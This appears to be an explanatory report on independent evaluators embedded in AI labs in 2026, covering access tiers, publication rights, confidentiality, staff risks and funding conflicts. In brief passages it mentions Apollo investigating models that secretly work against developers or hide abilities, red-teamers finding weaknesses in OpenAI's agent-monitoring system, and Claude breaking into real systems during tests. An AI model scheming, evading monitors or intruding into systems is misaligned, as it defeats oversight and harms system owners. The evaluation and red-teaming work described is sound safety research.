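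The published results still let readers see that the headline figure depends heavily on the choice of method. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

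METR could also publish some results from staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. Their answers came from informal polls and interviews, and the gap between 12 and two is a good reason not to treat such answers as measurements of research speed.

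### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators into the company and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the voluntary White House Accord. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

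The terms for independent reviews took longer to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have lab employees observe evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

A week later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish without approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover.

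These terms are much stronger than those for the November assessment, which METR began earlier under a separate arrangement. A useful test of them will be whether METR can publish the kind of evidence about training that Anthropic removed from that report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) still counts information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive.

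Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. When a lab cites an "independent evaluation", readers therefore need to know what access the evaluator had and whether it needed permission to publish.

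OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

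In thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they won't directly check OpenAI's biology or cyberattack ratings. Apollo's work could still affect those ratings, because a model that can hide its intentions may also be able to hide its abilities.

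Outsiders with close access have already found problems that a written report might have missed, because the labs did not know about them. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some.

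Preparing for outside scrutiny can also expose mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

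By December 2026, METR had a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed contracts for a first phase. Apollo could not yet have completed its four months. The Accord had left open who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and who they would report to.

### Confidential reports and required audits

Governments can check evidence that labs won't show the public, such as the confidential reports that the EU and California receive. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and its American counterpart details of their safeguards so that the institutes could look for weaknesses. Officials can ask questions, compare several labs, and keep dangerous details secret. But the public may never learn whether the officials found the evidence convincing.

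A required audit would not depend on a lab's goodwill. In 2026, Illinois addressed audits in SB 315, and California did so through a registry of auditors. A registry can help people find qualified auditors, but it does not by itself determine what they must examine or who chooses them. State rules could also be short-lived. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law.

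Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside review of the risk reports, but had not yet used it when The Next Web examined the company's oversight in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Some researchers think formal audits are premature. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or reject. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine.

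Her argument is strongest for loss of control. An auditor could still establish simpler facts, such as whether a lab ran the tests it described, reported all the scores and kept to its own thresholds. These checks would show whether the lab had been honest about the evidence, though they would not prove a rating correct.

### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may not be invited back, and there are few other labs to evaluate. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access later in the year, which is mildly reassuring. But this is only one evaluator and one lab, and outsiders can't see criticism that evaluators decided not to make.

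Staff who talk to evaluators may also take risks. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who are afraid to speak will tell an embedded evaluator less, so the terms of access should state what staff may discuss.

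Another objection is that the teams are too small. Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of large banks, where regulators station examiners on site. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He says six people can't keep up with everything a frontier lab produces. But they can investigate a few important claims thoroughly, and one serious fault may be enough to overturn a rating. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, particularly if they don't say which areas they had no time to examine.

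Confidentiality terms are harder to avoid, because a lab would have little reason to share its files without some promise of secrecy. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the lab's consent. Such terms do much less damage if the evaluator may disclose that the lab removed something, whether a conclusion depended on it, and whether the evaluator thinks the removal was justified.

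Another conflict of interest is financial. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR is better placed to avoid this conflict because it raised about $71 million in donation commitments in six months. Few small evaluators can expect donations on that scale, so a shared fund or a levy on the labs might be a better way to pay for this work.

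Independent evaluators would still face a scientific problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Even an evaluator working under ideal terms could only report this uncertainty honestly.

Critics quoted by CNBC compare the labs' role in writing these rules to letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's approval. Under the voluntary arrangements, an evaluator who finds a rating unconvincing can publish that opinion, but the lab can still release the model.
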